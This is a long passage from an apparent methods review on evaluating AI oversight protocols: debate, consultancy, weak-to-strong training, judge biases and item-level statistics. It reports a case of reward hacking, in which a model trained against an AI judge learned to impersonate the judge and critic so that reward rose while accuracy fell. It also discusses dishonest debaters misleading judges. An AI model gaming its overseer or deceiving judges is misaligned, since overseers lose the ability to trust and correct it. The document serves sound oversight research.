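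In experiments on four image datasets, balancing the student's data generally increased its gain from weak-to-strong training when the supervisor had learned from balanced data, but reduced the gain when the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, models and minority shares.

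These were image classifiers in which only the final layer was trained, and language models may behave differently. Still, the theory guarantees a gain, given enough unlabelled data, only when unusual cases make up the same share of the labelled and unlabelled data, as they do after a random split. In real oversight, the labelled cases are likely to be the ones people could check, so unusual cases will probably be rarer among them than in the unlabelled data.

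### What counts as hard

Studies of easy-to-hard generalization disagree about whether it works, partly because they mean different things by "hard". *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* grades questions by six human measures, such as school year, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps, and by one measure based on models. Its main result is the supervision gap recovered:

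(trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. For Llama 2 models on four datasets, this was usually between 70% and 100%, but it fell when the examples were much easier than the questions. On university science questions, it was 74% with examples from the eighth year of school and 57% with examples from the third.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of each question in six datasets from the published answers of more than 4,000 models. They used an item response theory model without a discrimination term. They then sorted each dataset into ten equal-sized groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group, and tested it on the other nine.

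Training helped most on groups close in difficulty to the training group. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, training on the easiest group helped on the next few groups, but the benefit faded about halfway up the difficulty scale. When the training and test groups differed greatly in difficulty, models sometimes did worse than with no training, whether the training group was the easier or the harder one. Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated easy-to-hard generalization.

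| | *Unreasonable Effectiveness* | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Hard" means | Mostly hard for people | Hard for models |
| Difficulty groups | Easy, medium and hard | Ten |
| Training | A few examples in the prompt, or light training on 160 | Five passes over one group, changing the whole model |
| Compared with | Training on hard examples | No training |

The human-based and model-based definitions of difficulty classify very different questions as hard. In the first study, the model-based measure had a correlation of at most 0.14 with any human one on ARC, a set of school science questions. Kordi and colleagues found correlations that were mostly near zero, though the correlation for the number of reasoning steps reached 0.49 on GSM8K. Questions that people call hard are spread almost evenly over the ten model-based groups. A "hard" test set chosen by school year therefore contains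 many questions that are easy for models, and a model can do well on it without generalizing to anything difficult.

Suppose a technique is right on 90% of the questions that are hard for people but easy for models, and on 45% of those that are hard for both. It will be 81% accurate on a test set where 80% of the questions are of the first kind, but 58.5% accurate in deployment if only 30% of the questions there are.

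The supervision gap recovered compares the gain from training on easy questions with the gain from training on hard ones, so it can be high even when both gains are small. If an untrained model scores 50%, easy training gives 51% and hard training gives 51.2%, then easy training recovers 83% of the gap. In one test of three Llama models on MMLU, the gap recovered was 109%, 75% and 97%, but scores after easy and hard training never differed by more than 0.4 points. For the model at 75%, this means that hard training added less than two points, so there was hardly any gap to recover. Kordi and colleagues couldn't calculate this measure because they never tested a model on new questions from the group it had trained on.

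The disagreement also has causes unrelated to difficulty. Training for five passes over a small group of questions (about 117 for ARC) may damage a model that could already answer them, whereas putting ten examples in a prompt leaves its weights unchanged. Leakage may distort the model-based ranking, since a question that was in the training data of thousands of models will look easy.

For oversight, it makes sense to choose training examples by how difficult they are for people, because people have to label them. Test items should be hard for people, and results should be reported separately for items that are easy for models and items that are hard for models.

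### Checks for each property

An evaluator can apply most of these checks to an existing dataset before building a new one.

| Property | Why it inflates success | How to detect it | How to build items without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth is the most salient feature | A method that follows the strongest feature looks truthful | Add cues unrelated to truth and see whether labels follow them | Include competing features from deployment, as often as they occur there |
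| One class carries an accidental marker | The method can score well by using the marker | Predict the labels from the marker alone | Produce good and bad items by the same process |
| The training set is balanced | Unlabelled data in use may contain few bad cases, or none | Retrain with 50%, 99% and 100% good examples | Keep the deployment mix in training and add bad cases only to the test set |
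| Every question has an answer | Misplaced confidence never shows | Compare the spread of scores on answerable and unanswerable items | Add unanswerable items on the same subject and in the same format |
| The answer key helps to set up the method | Users without labels can't make the same choices | Fix the probe's orientation and layer before scoring | Make these choices on a separate set of easy labelled items |
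| The model has seen the items | Recall passes for elicited knowledge | Let the base model continue past its answer, and try altered items | Write new items after the model's training ends and keep them private |
| The supervisor's errors are hard to imitate | The student ignores errors that it might copy from people | Count how often the student repeats them | Use labels with real human mistakes |
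| Supervisor and student share one random split | The supervisor labels familiar material | Vary the source and the share of unusual cases | Train the supervisor on checkable cases and have it label the others |
| "Hard" has only one definition | Items that are hard for people may be easy for models | Report results by human and by model difficulty | Include enough items that are hard for both |

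## Dataset properties that inflate debate and assisted-judging results

The result of a debate experiment depends on the items and also on what the judge can see, which answers are available, and what the judge already believes. Researchers have often set these conditions in ways that probably make judging easier than it will be in deployment.

### A text that the judge cannot see

Much of the evidence for debate comes from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension questions about long stories that the sandwiching experiment also used. In the first of these studies, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), people who knew a passage wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both did not help judges who had not read the whole passage. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans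 Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments.

Michael and colleagues changed the design so that judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters chose to show them. Debaters had 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of which could be quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges could question the debaters, gave a probability after every round, and lost a few points for each extra round. Most of the 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues kept the hidden story and the verified quotations but used language models as debaters.

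| Judges and debaters | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |
| Models judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

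These models are long out of date, but the pattern is still informative. In the earlier study, debate had no advantage when GPT-4 debated, and GPT-4 quoted only about a third as much of the story per round as the human debaters did.

Khan and colleagues tested how quotations affect a judge's accuracy, using GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. When debaters could argue but not quote, the judge became less accurate because a debater with the wrong answer could lie about the story. The judge was most accurate when debaters could quote but not argue.

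A verified quotation gives the judge a fact that the judge lacked and neither debater can fake, so the judge only has to read it. When the judge already has all the material, an opponent can reveal nothing new and can only claim that a step in the reasoning fails. Judging that claim may take as much skill as checking the step unaided. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also conclude from the QuALITY studies that some of the gains came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

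Michael and colleagues tried to limit the problem by keeping only questions that readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context. Even so, their human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so a few short passages were usually enough.

This matters when someone extrapolates from such a test to deployment. Suppose a quotation settles 70% of the test questions, and judges answer 95% of those and 60% of the others correctly. Their overall accuracy is 84.5%. If a quotation settled only 10% of deployment cases, the same judges would be right on 63.5% of them.

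In 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the comparison to nine tasks, with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the judge could not see a text that the debaters could. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw; five of these covered subjects such as science, mathematics and logic, and one included images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters. Debate beat consultancy across all the tasks, but its advantage over a judge answering alone mostly disappeared when there was no hidden text.

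| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone: hidden text | Debate compared with answering alone: five text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | better | worse |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most relevant judges for oversight because they were weaker than the debaters, but not hopelessly so. They gained a little or nothing. On the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when given the text directly, which a real reviewer would ask for.

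### Two answers, one of them true

Nearly all of these experiments give the judge two answers and guarantee that exactly one is right. Reviewers in deployment usually see a single answer and must accept or reject it.

Comparing is easier than accepting or rejecting. Suppose a judge forms an impression of how convincing each answer is, and these impressions follow two normal distributions of equal spread, one for true answers and one for false, whose means are d standard deviations apart. Standard signal detection theory then gives

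accuracy on pairs = Φ(d/√2)
accuracy on single answers = Φ(d/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and half of the single answers are true. With d = 1.5, the judge is right on 86% of pairs but only 77% of single answers. Accuracy on pairs is the same quantity as AUROC and needs no cut-off, so a judge who tends to approve too much would do worse still on single answers but lose nothing on pairs.

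The guarantee that one answer is right also lets judges work by elimination. A judge who catches the debater for answer B in a lie can choose A without examining it. If a fifth of the pairs in deployment contained no right answer, a judge who is 84% accurate on the other pairs would choose a right answer in only 67% of all pairs.

Results also depend on how researchers choose the wrong answer. For QuALITY, Michael, Khan and their colleagues used the wrong option that readers most often marked as the best distractor. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* paired the right answer with a random wrong one. A random wrong answer is often easier to dismiss, which raises accuracy for judges with and without help and can leave less room for debate to improve it.

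Both QuALITY studies removed most **ambiguous questions** before the experiment by keeping only those on which every reader with unlimited time had agreed with the answer key. Even so, the debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment rated the official answer as totally arguable in 10% of debates and as probably or definitely wrong in another 3%. Judges were instructed to handle such cases by working out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct.

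In deployment, there is no question writer whose intent must be guessed. As Michael and colleagues point out, the right answer may then depend on the user's situation and goals. The debaters would have to find these out, and a dishonest debater could persuade the user to interpret the question in a way that leads to a harmful answer. Researchers can't detect this problem with a test that contains only clear questions.

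### A consultant who has to defend a false answer

Assigning the consultant's answer by coin flip gives debate and consultancy the same 50% baseline and provides many cases with a dishonest expert, but it also means that a judge who always trusts the consultant does no better than chance.

In Michael and colleagues' experiment with human consultants, judges' accuracy depended heavily on that coin flip. Judges were right 60% of the time when the consultant was lying. Their overall accuracy of 74% implies about 88% when the consultant was honest, if the flips came out roughly even. Reweighting the 60% and 88% figures shows how accurate judges would be with a consultant who is right more often.

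| Consultant is right | Judge's accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy of always agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 50% |
| 75% | 81% | 75% |
| 90% | 85% | 90% |

Debate's 84% accuracy would probably change little, since the debaters defend both answers whatever the expert believes. Its ten-point lead would therefore disappear if the consultant were right 90% of the time, and a judge who always accepted the consultant's answer would beat both methods. This calculation assumes that judges treat each kind of consultant as they did in the experiment. But judges who knew that the consultant was usually right would trust it more, and the consultant's mistakes would tend to fall on harder questions.

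In **open consultancy**, the model argues for the answer it believes. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compared this with open debate, in which an opponent attacks the model's chosen answer. On the hidden-text tasks, where the model chose correctly 88% of the time, judges were more accurate with open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both methods, and the weaker judges did worse with debate.

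Judges noticed the model's wrong answers much more often in debate, but they also rejected somewhat more of its right answers. Catching wrong answers matters most when the verdicts are used to train the model, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. An evaluator should therefore report accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers, along with the accuracy a judge would get by always agreeing with the model.

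In another baseline, the judge sees arguments for both answers, but the advocates cannot respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this double consultancy.

| Questions | Single consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate leads single consultancy by nine points, but when the judge in consultancy also hears both sides, the lead shrinks to 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones. Hearing both sides therefore accounts for nearly all of debate's benefit on easy questions and about 60% of it on hard ones, where the exchange between the debaters may account for the rest.

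Forcing a model to defend a false answer can also make the test too easy, because developers have trained most models to be honest. With GPT-4 as the consultant, Michael and colleagues' judges were right 87% of the time when it was lying and 74% when it was telling the truth, because it lied badly. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when assigned the wrong side. A model that lies badly raises accuracy in both consultancy and debate, so the effect on debate's lead over consultancy is uncertain, but both accuracies are higher than they would be against a model that lies well.

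### Tasks where the judge sees everything

Elasky and colleagues removed several of these advantages at once. A proposer wrote its own solution and a critic decided whether to agree with it, so neither had to defend a position it rejected. The judge saw the problem, the solution and both arguments, then labeled the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Software could grade both.

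| Task | Debater and judge | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy (points) | Judges that checked for themselves: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
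| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The last column covers correct verdicts and comes from a review of the judges' written reasoning.

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's objection rather than summarize it as testimony. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped. In those pairings, debate raised judges to about the critic's own level, within three points of its macro-F1, but no further. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did much less checking after reading the critique.

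In all five pairings, including the two where debate made no difference, the stronger model was better at recognizing correct solutions than at producing them. This gap, though the more obvious explanation, therefore does not explain why debate made a difference in only some pairings.

The critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all of the gain, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. The gain came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. In the first Qwen pairing, a simpler judge prompt halved debate's lead over consultancy, because consultancy improved while debate stayed about the same. An evaluator who tried only one prompt could therefore have reported either the full lead or half of it.

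Five pairings are too few to establish the rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which condition matters. The pairings that gained were also the most capable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

If the rule holds, the choice of items largely determines the result. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%, which left a lot of room for a critic to help. Suppose debate adds 14 points of accuracy on items where the critic has an advantage and nothing elsewhere. A test made up entirely of such items will show a gain of 14 points, but if they make up only 30% of deployment cases, the gain in deployment will be about 4 points. Elasky and colleagues advise measuring the critic and the judge separately on the intended kind of case before relying on debate. Those measurements still require known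 answers for a sample of such cases.

### Training on answers that software can check

The experiments so far use debate to obtain verdicts, but its main purpose is to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate training on competition-style mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged them without seeing the answer key.

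Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its outputs impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic trained to attack each solution, both the judge's verdicts and the solutions stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of 4.7 points, or 45% of the performance gap, measured from the accuracy of training with the AI judge alone rather than from the weak judge's own score.

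Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. On tasks without an answer key, developers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so they would not know when to stop training.

Debate worked only with a limit of up to 150 words on the critic's length. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, which the judge favoured. Without an answer key, developers could still notice such a lopsided win rate, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a chosen limit had restored the judge's accuracy or was stopping the critic from explaining a subtle error.

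Every task in the study can be checked automatically. Kenton and colleagues say oversight is most needed for work such as summaries of long documents, open-ended research and value judgements, and they call transfer to such domains the most critical open question. They expect judges to find persuasive but unsound arguments harder to detect when there is no objective answer, which would make the mathematics result too optimistic.

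One feature of the mathematics task could deflate the results. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, so even after a flawed step was found, it might still have had to solve the problem itself. A critic could be more useful on a task where a single serious flaw is enough to reject the work.

### What the judge already believes

QuALITY judges start with almost no opinion. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's initial probability was between 45% and 55%. People reviewing real claims often have strong views, and those who start with none may be unusually easy to mislead. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which language models argued for true and false claims. People with little confidence in their initial answer found both kinds of argument equally persuasive, while those already confident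 in the truth resisted falsehoods somewhat better. Confidence alone is not much protection, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges who had their own opinions, using claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views, consultancy lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. These results cover only claims about one disease.

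*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used more topics. Its 100 pairs of true and false statements, written by hand, covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, with ten pairs for each. Each false statement was consistent with a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to accept a false claim about American policy on them. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs. Across five experiments, 507 people judged arguments by Claude Opus 4.5.

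People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The improvement within the debate group is fairly convincing, but the comparison with consultancy is weaker. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, which left more wrong answers to correct. The percentages imply 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups of that size, the final difference of 8.9 points has a standard error of about 7.6, so it could easily be due to chance.

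The items also limit the conclusion. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no domain experts checked the statements and that the difficulty comes from unfamiliar facts rather than long chains of reasoning. Choosing topics on which a false general belief leads to false specific ones is a good way to study how people change their minds, but does not show how often reviewers of AI work hold such beliefs. The ten statements on each topic are related, so the 100 statements provide less evidence than 100 independent ones would.

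#### When people know what the model thinks

In deployment, people often know the model's answer before they start checking it, and they know the model is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this situation with models that are now old. The title refers to the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. The model's answer was right on exactly three of the four, and participants knew that it was usually right. After questioning the model, they were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Half of them had first read arguments for both answers, which made no significant difference to accuracy overall but improved it on the questions the model got wrong.

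The second study gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each and about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half also received a list of points to look up, which the model wrote to help them check its answer. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. On average, research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, and a bonus for correct answers did not prevent this. Ten people who researched the questions without AI help also averaged 73%, though their scores varied widely.

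A test in which the model is right half the time can't measure this kind of deference. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. Carro and colleagues' experiment isn't an example, because they told the consultant which statement to defend instead of letting it choose.

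Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model beat both the model and people alone. On the MMLU exam questions, participants were right less often when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Some of their success could have come from answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said. This strategy works if people know some answers that the model doesn't. A dataset with many such questions will make assisted judging look effective even if nobody can detect the model's mistakes, and the benefit will shrink as models learn more.

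### Model judges in place of people

Most of the larger experiments use AI models as judges because models are cheap and fast. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from models. In their study, models and people responded differently to the same debates.

| Judge, with no beliefs added | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
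| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% (not significant) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so a debate gave them less new information. Carro and colleagues therefore also prompted models to hold the true or false general belief. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate barely changed overall accuracy (52.3% to 50.8%), but accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for judges prompted with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for those prompted with the false one. The overall effect therefore depends on the mix of judges. Debate would raise accuracy by 1.3 points if 90% of judges held the true belief, and lower it by 4.3 points if only 10% did. A prompted belief is also a poor substitute for a person's conviction, because the model may just be following instructions.

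Khan and colleagues also found that their older models were overconfident when judging debates, whereas people were underconfident. The model judges preferred longer arguments, sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, and sometimes believed quotations that the software had not verified. People were more accurate than the models with every method. However, Khan and colleagues had trained 30 people and kept the 21 whose verdicts agreed best with others' and whose explanations were good, so an ordinary reviewer might do worse.

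*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* suggests that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, so the models get little training in judging debates. This could make debate look less useful than it would with human or specially trained judges.

A model judge is the right judge to test if the same model will do the judging in deployment. Model judges are also useful for exploring a design, such as testing on thousands of items whether rebuttals or quotations matter, before paying people to confirm the main result. But results from model judges predict people's accuracy and confidence poorly, and even the direction of an effect may not hold for people.

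To estimate how much debate helps people, an evaluator can combine human and model verdicts, as in the earlier method for combining AI and expert labels. Suppose debate raises model judges' accuracy by 2 points on 5,000 items. On a random sample of 300 items of the same kind, it raises people's accuracy by 12 points and the models' by 3. The estimate for people is 2 + (12 − 3), or 11 points. The model verdicts make this estimate more precise only if debate tends to help people and models on the same items.

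### Which biases have good evidence

| Property | Likely direction of bias | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge can't see a text that debaters can quote | Inflates debate's gain over the judge alone | Fairly strong: tests with people and models, a test of quotation itself, and nine tasks | Give the judge all the material that a real reviewer would have |
| Two answers, exactly one of them right | Inflates accuracy | Thin: follows from theory, but these experiments don't compare pairs with single answers | Ask judges to accept or reject single answers, and include pairs with no right answer |
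| Ambiguous questions removed | Probably inflates accuracy | Thin: no direct test | Keep some, with graded labels and a stated user and purpose |
| The consultant must be wrong half the time | Inflates debate's lead over consultancy | Fairly strong: the lead shrinks or disappears against stronger baselines | Add open consultancy, arguments for both sides, and always agreeing |
| Models argue badly for false answers | Inflates accuracy; effect on debate's lead unclear | Moderate: seen in two studies of older models | Train the models to win, or use ones without honesty training |
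| The critic is much better than the judge on the chosen items | Inflates the gain if deployment lacks this gap | Thin: five pairings of models | Measure critic and judge separately on deployment-like items |
| Software can check the final answer | Unclear, probably inflates | Thin: the training study has no uncheckable tasks for comparison | Add tasks that experts mark by hand |
| People know answers that the model doesn't | Inflates the benefit of working with a model | Thin: a reanalysis of one experiment | Use questions outside the judges' knowledge, and test them alone first |
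| Judges start with no opinion, or with a mix of beliefs set by the researchers | Either way | Moderate for beliefs affecting verdicts, thin for how common they are | Record beliefs beforehand, and tell judges how often the model is right |
| Models judge in place of people | Either way | Moderate: clear differences, but on few topics | Have people judge a random subset of the same items |

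## Analysing results when the items are themselves a sample

Suppose an evaluator has dealt with these biases and finds that, on 20 questions, 40 judges reach the right verdict 10 percentage points more often with debate than with consultancy. Another 40 judges would have produced a somewhat different figure, and so would another 20 questions. Researchers routinely estimate how much the choice of judges could have changed a result, but many ignore the choice of questions.

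### Clark's fallacy

In 1973 Herbert Clark criticized how his fellow psychologists analysed language experiments. Suppose students read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. A researcher would average each student's times and test the difference against the variation among students. A significant result meant that other students would probably also read those 20 nouns faster than those 20 verbs, but the researcher would conclude that people read nouns faster than verbs in general.

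Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A factor is fixed if the researcher cares only about the versions in the study, such as debate and consultancy. It is random if those versions stand for others the researcher could have picked, as judges and questions usually do. Wolsiefer makes the same point about tests of implicit attitudes. If an analysis ignores variation among stimuli, it supports conclusions about new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli.

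Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to estimate the error rates of several tests. In extreme cases, the tests that treated only participants or only items as random gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should have.

Clark's remedy was to run both tests and combine them. Each gives an F ratio, which compares the difference between conditions with the noise around it. If F₁ comes from the variation among participants and F₂ from the variation among items, the combined value is at least

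min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

With 40 students and 40 words, F₁ = 9 and F₂ = 5 are each significant at the 5% level. Combined, they give a min F′ of 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.08, so a result can pass both tests separately and still not be significant when they are combined. Forster and Dickinson found that min F′ is too conservative when items vary little.

If researchers repeat a study with new participants but the same items, they can't tell whether the result holds for other items. Research on the "risky shift", the idea that groups take bigger risks than individuals, relied almost entirely on one set of stimuli, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative. Much of the evidence on debate comes from one set of stories, QuALITY, so a convincing replication needs new texts as well as new judges.

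### Judges and items in one analysis

Modern software can handle both kinds of variation at once. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) recommended mixed models, which combine fixed and random factors, for this purpose. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, extended the approach to many experimental designs. In a crossed design, where all the judges see all the items, their model amounts to

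score = overall average + effect of the protocol + judge's general ability + judge's own response to the protocol + item's general easiness + item's own response to the protocol + remaining noise

The full model also allows for particular judges who do unusually well or badly on particular items.

A judge who has seen a question in a debate can't then judge it afresh in consultancy. Judd and colleagues describe a counterbalanced design that avoids this. Half the judges see questions 1–10 with debate and 11–20 with consultancy, and the other half see the reverse. Every judge and every item then contributes to both protocols, so general ability and general easiness cancel out of the comparison. With m items and n judges, the variance of the measured difference is approximately

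σ²_item/m + σ²_judge/n + σ²_residual/(mn)

Here σ_item is the standard deviation across items of the true difference between the protocols. It is large if debate helps a lot on some questions and misleads judges on others. σ_judge is the same quantity across judges, and σ_residual covers the remaining noise.

In this invented example, σ_item is 0.30 and σ_judge is 0.15. A reasonable value for σ_residual is 0.8 if verdicts are either right or wrong and about 80% are right, because 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64 = 0.8².

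| Items | Judges | Verdicts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 160 | 3,200 | 7.0 |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 6.7 |
| 80 | 40 | 3,200 | 4.3 |

With 20 items, the standard error can't fall below 0.30/√20, or 0.067, however many judges take part. Even at that minimum, the 95% interval is about ±14 points, so an observed gain of 10 points could easily be due to which questions were sampled. Quadrupling the number of items reduces the standard error by more than three points, compared with less than one point for quadrupling the number of judges.

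An analysis that leaves out the item term gets worse as judges are added. With 20 items and 40 judges, it gives a standard error of about 3.7 points when the correct figure is about 7.7. If debate and consultancy were equally good on average, the evaluator would find a "significant" difference about 35% of the time, and with 160 judges about 60% of the time.

In the R package lme4, the corresponding model for numerical scores is

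score ~ protocol + (protocol | judge) + (protocol | item)

A logistic version of the model suits right-or-wrong verdicts better. Including "protocol" inside the brackets lets its effect differ between judges or items. With (1 | item) instead, the model allows some items to be easier than others but assumes that debate helps equally on all of them. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that mark short answers, compared the two approaches and found that the simpler models could give overly optimistic or unstable conclusions because they treat real differences between items as noise.

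Many experiments use one AI model as the judge. Running that model 10,000 times reduces the residual noise, but the judge variance term stays at σ²_judge/1 because n, the number of judges, is still 1. The evaluator can treat the judge as fixed and make a claim about that model alone, but a claim about AI judges in general needs a sample of models.

#### The ceiling on power

Judd and colleagues also built on a power analysis they had published in 2014. Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. If the number of items is fixed, power usually levels off below 100% as participants are added, contrary to what researchers often assume.

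In their main example, each item appears in only one condition, as when judges review one set of short answers and another set of long ones. Differences in how easy the items are don't cancel out in this design, so it needs more items than a comparison of two protocols on the same items. For a medium effect (half a standard deviation), their formula gives these ceilings with unlimited participants.

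| Items in total | Share of variance due to items | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 47% |
| 8 | 30% | 19% |
| 32 | 10% | 99% |
| 32 | 30% | 70% |

The first two rows are plausible. Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research on judging deception, in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets for them to judge.

An evaluator could raise power by choosing items that closely resemble one another, since this reduces σ_item. But the result would then apply only to similarly uniform items, and the items encountered in deployment are unlikely to be that uniform.

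### Topics, sources and datasets

The variance formula treats each item as an independent draw. But results tend to be similar on questions about the same story or by the same author, which reduces the effective sample size, as the section on drawing items showed. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing model evaluations, cites a finding from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that standard errors that account for clustering can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. When they are three times as large, the sample is only as informative as one with a ninth as many independent items. *evalci* describes clusters of repeated answers to one question, but the same reasoning applies to different questions with a shared source.

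The precision of a claim about "tasks" or "subjects" depends on the number of datasets, because another evaluator would probably choose different ones. Suppose debate improves accuracy by 2, 10 and 18 points on three datasets. The average is 10 and the standard deviation is 8, so the standard error is 8/√3, or 4.6 points. Because the spread is estimated from only three values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval therefore runs from about −10 to 30 points, even if each dataset contains ten thousand questions.

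| Datasets | 95% interval when the standard deviation is 8 points |
|---|---|
| 2 | ±72 |
| 3 | ±20 |
| 5 | ±10 |
| 10 | ±6 |
| 20 | ±4 |

The 2024 comparison of debate on nine tasks included three tasks in which debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge. A claim about hidden-text tasks in general has a sample size of three, even though those tasks contained 384 questions. When a study represents each subject by a single dataset, each subject has what Wells and Windschitl call a functional sample size of one.

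Some recent evaluations include datasets or clusters as random factors. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), a study of systems that search for relevant documents, models the difficulty of each dataset and of each query within it. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends a similar model for comparing several AI models on clustered questions. It also warns that the usual Tukey correction for multiple comparisons is only approximate in such a model, which matters when comparing debate with three or four alternatives.

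Both models allow datasets or clusters to differ in difficulty but not in how far one system is ahead of another. In the example with gains of 2, 10 and 18 points, either model would treat the differences between the gains as noise in individual questions, and with thousands of questions the interval would be far too narrow. The analyst needs to let the protocol's effect vary by dataset, but that variation is hard to estimate from three datasets, so it is simpler and more honest to report the three gains.

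### What to report

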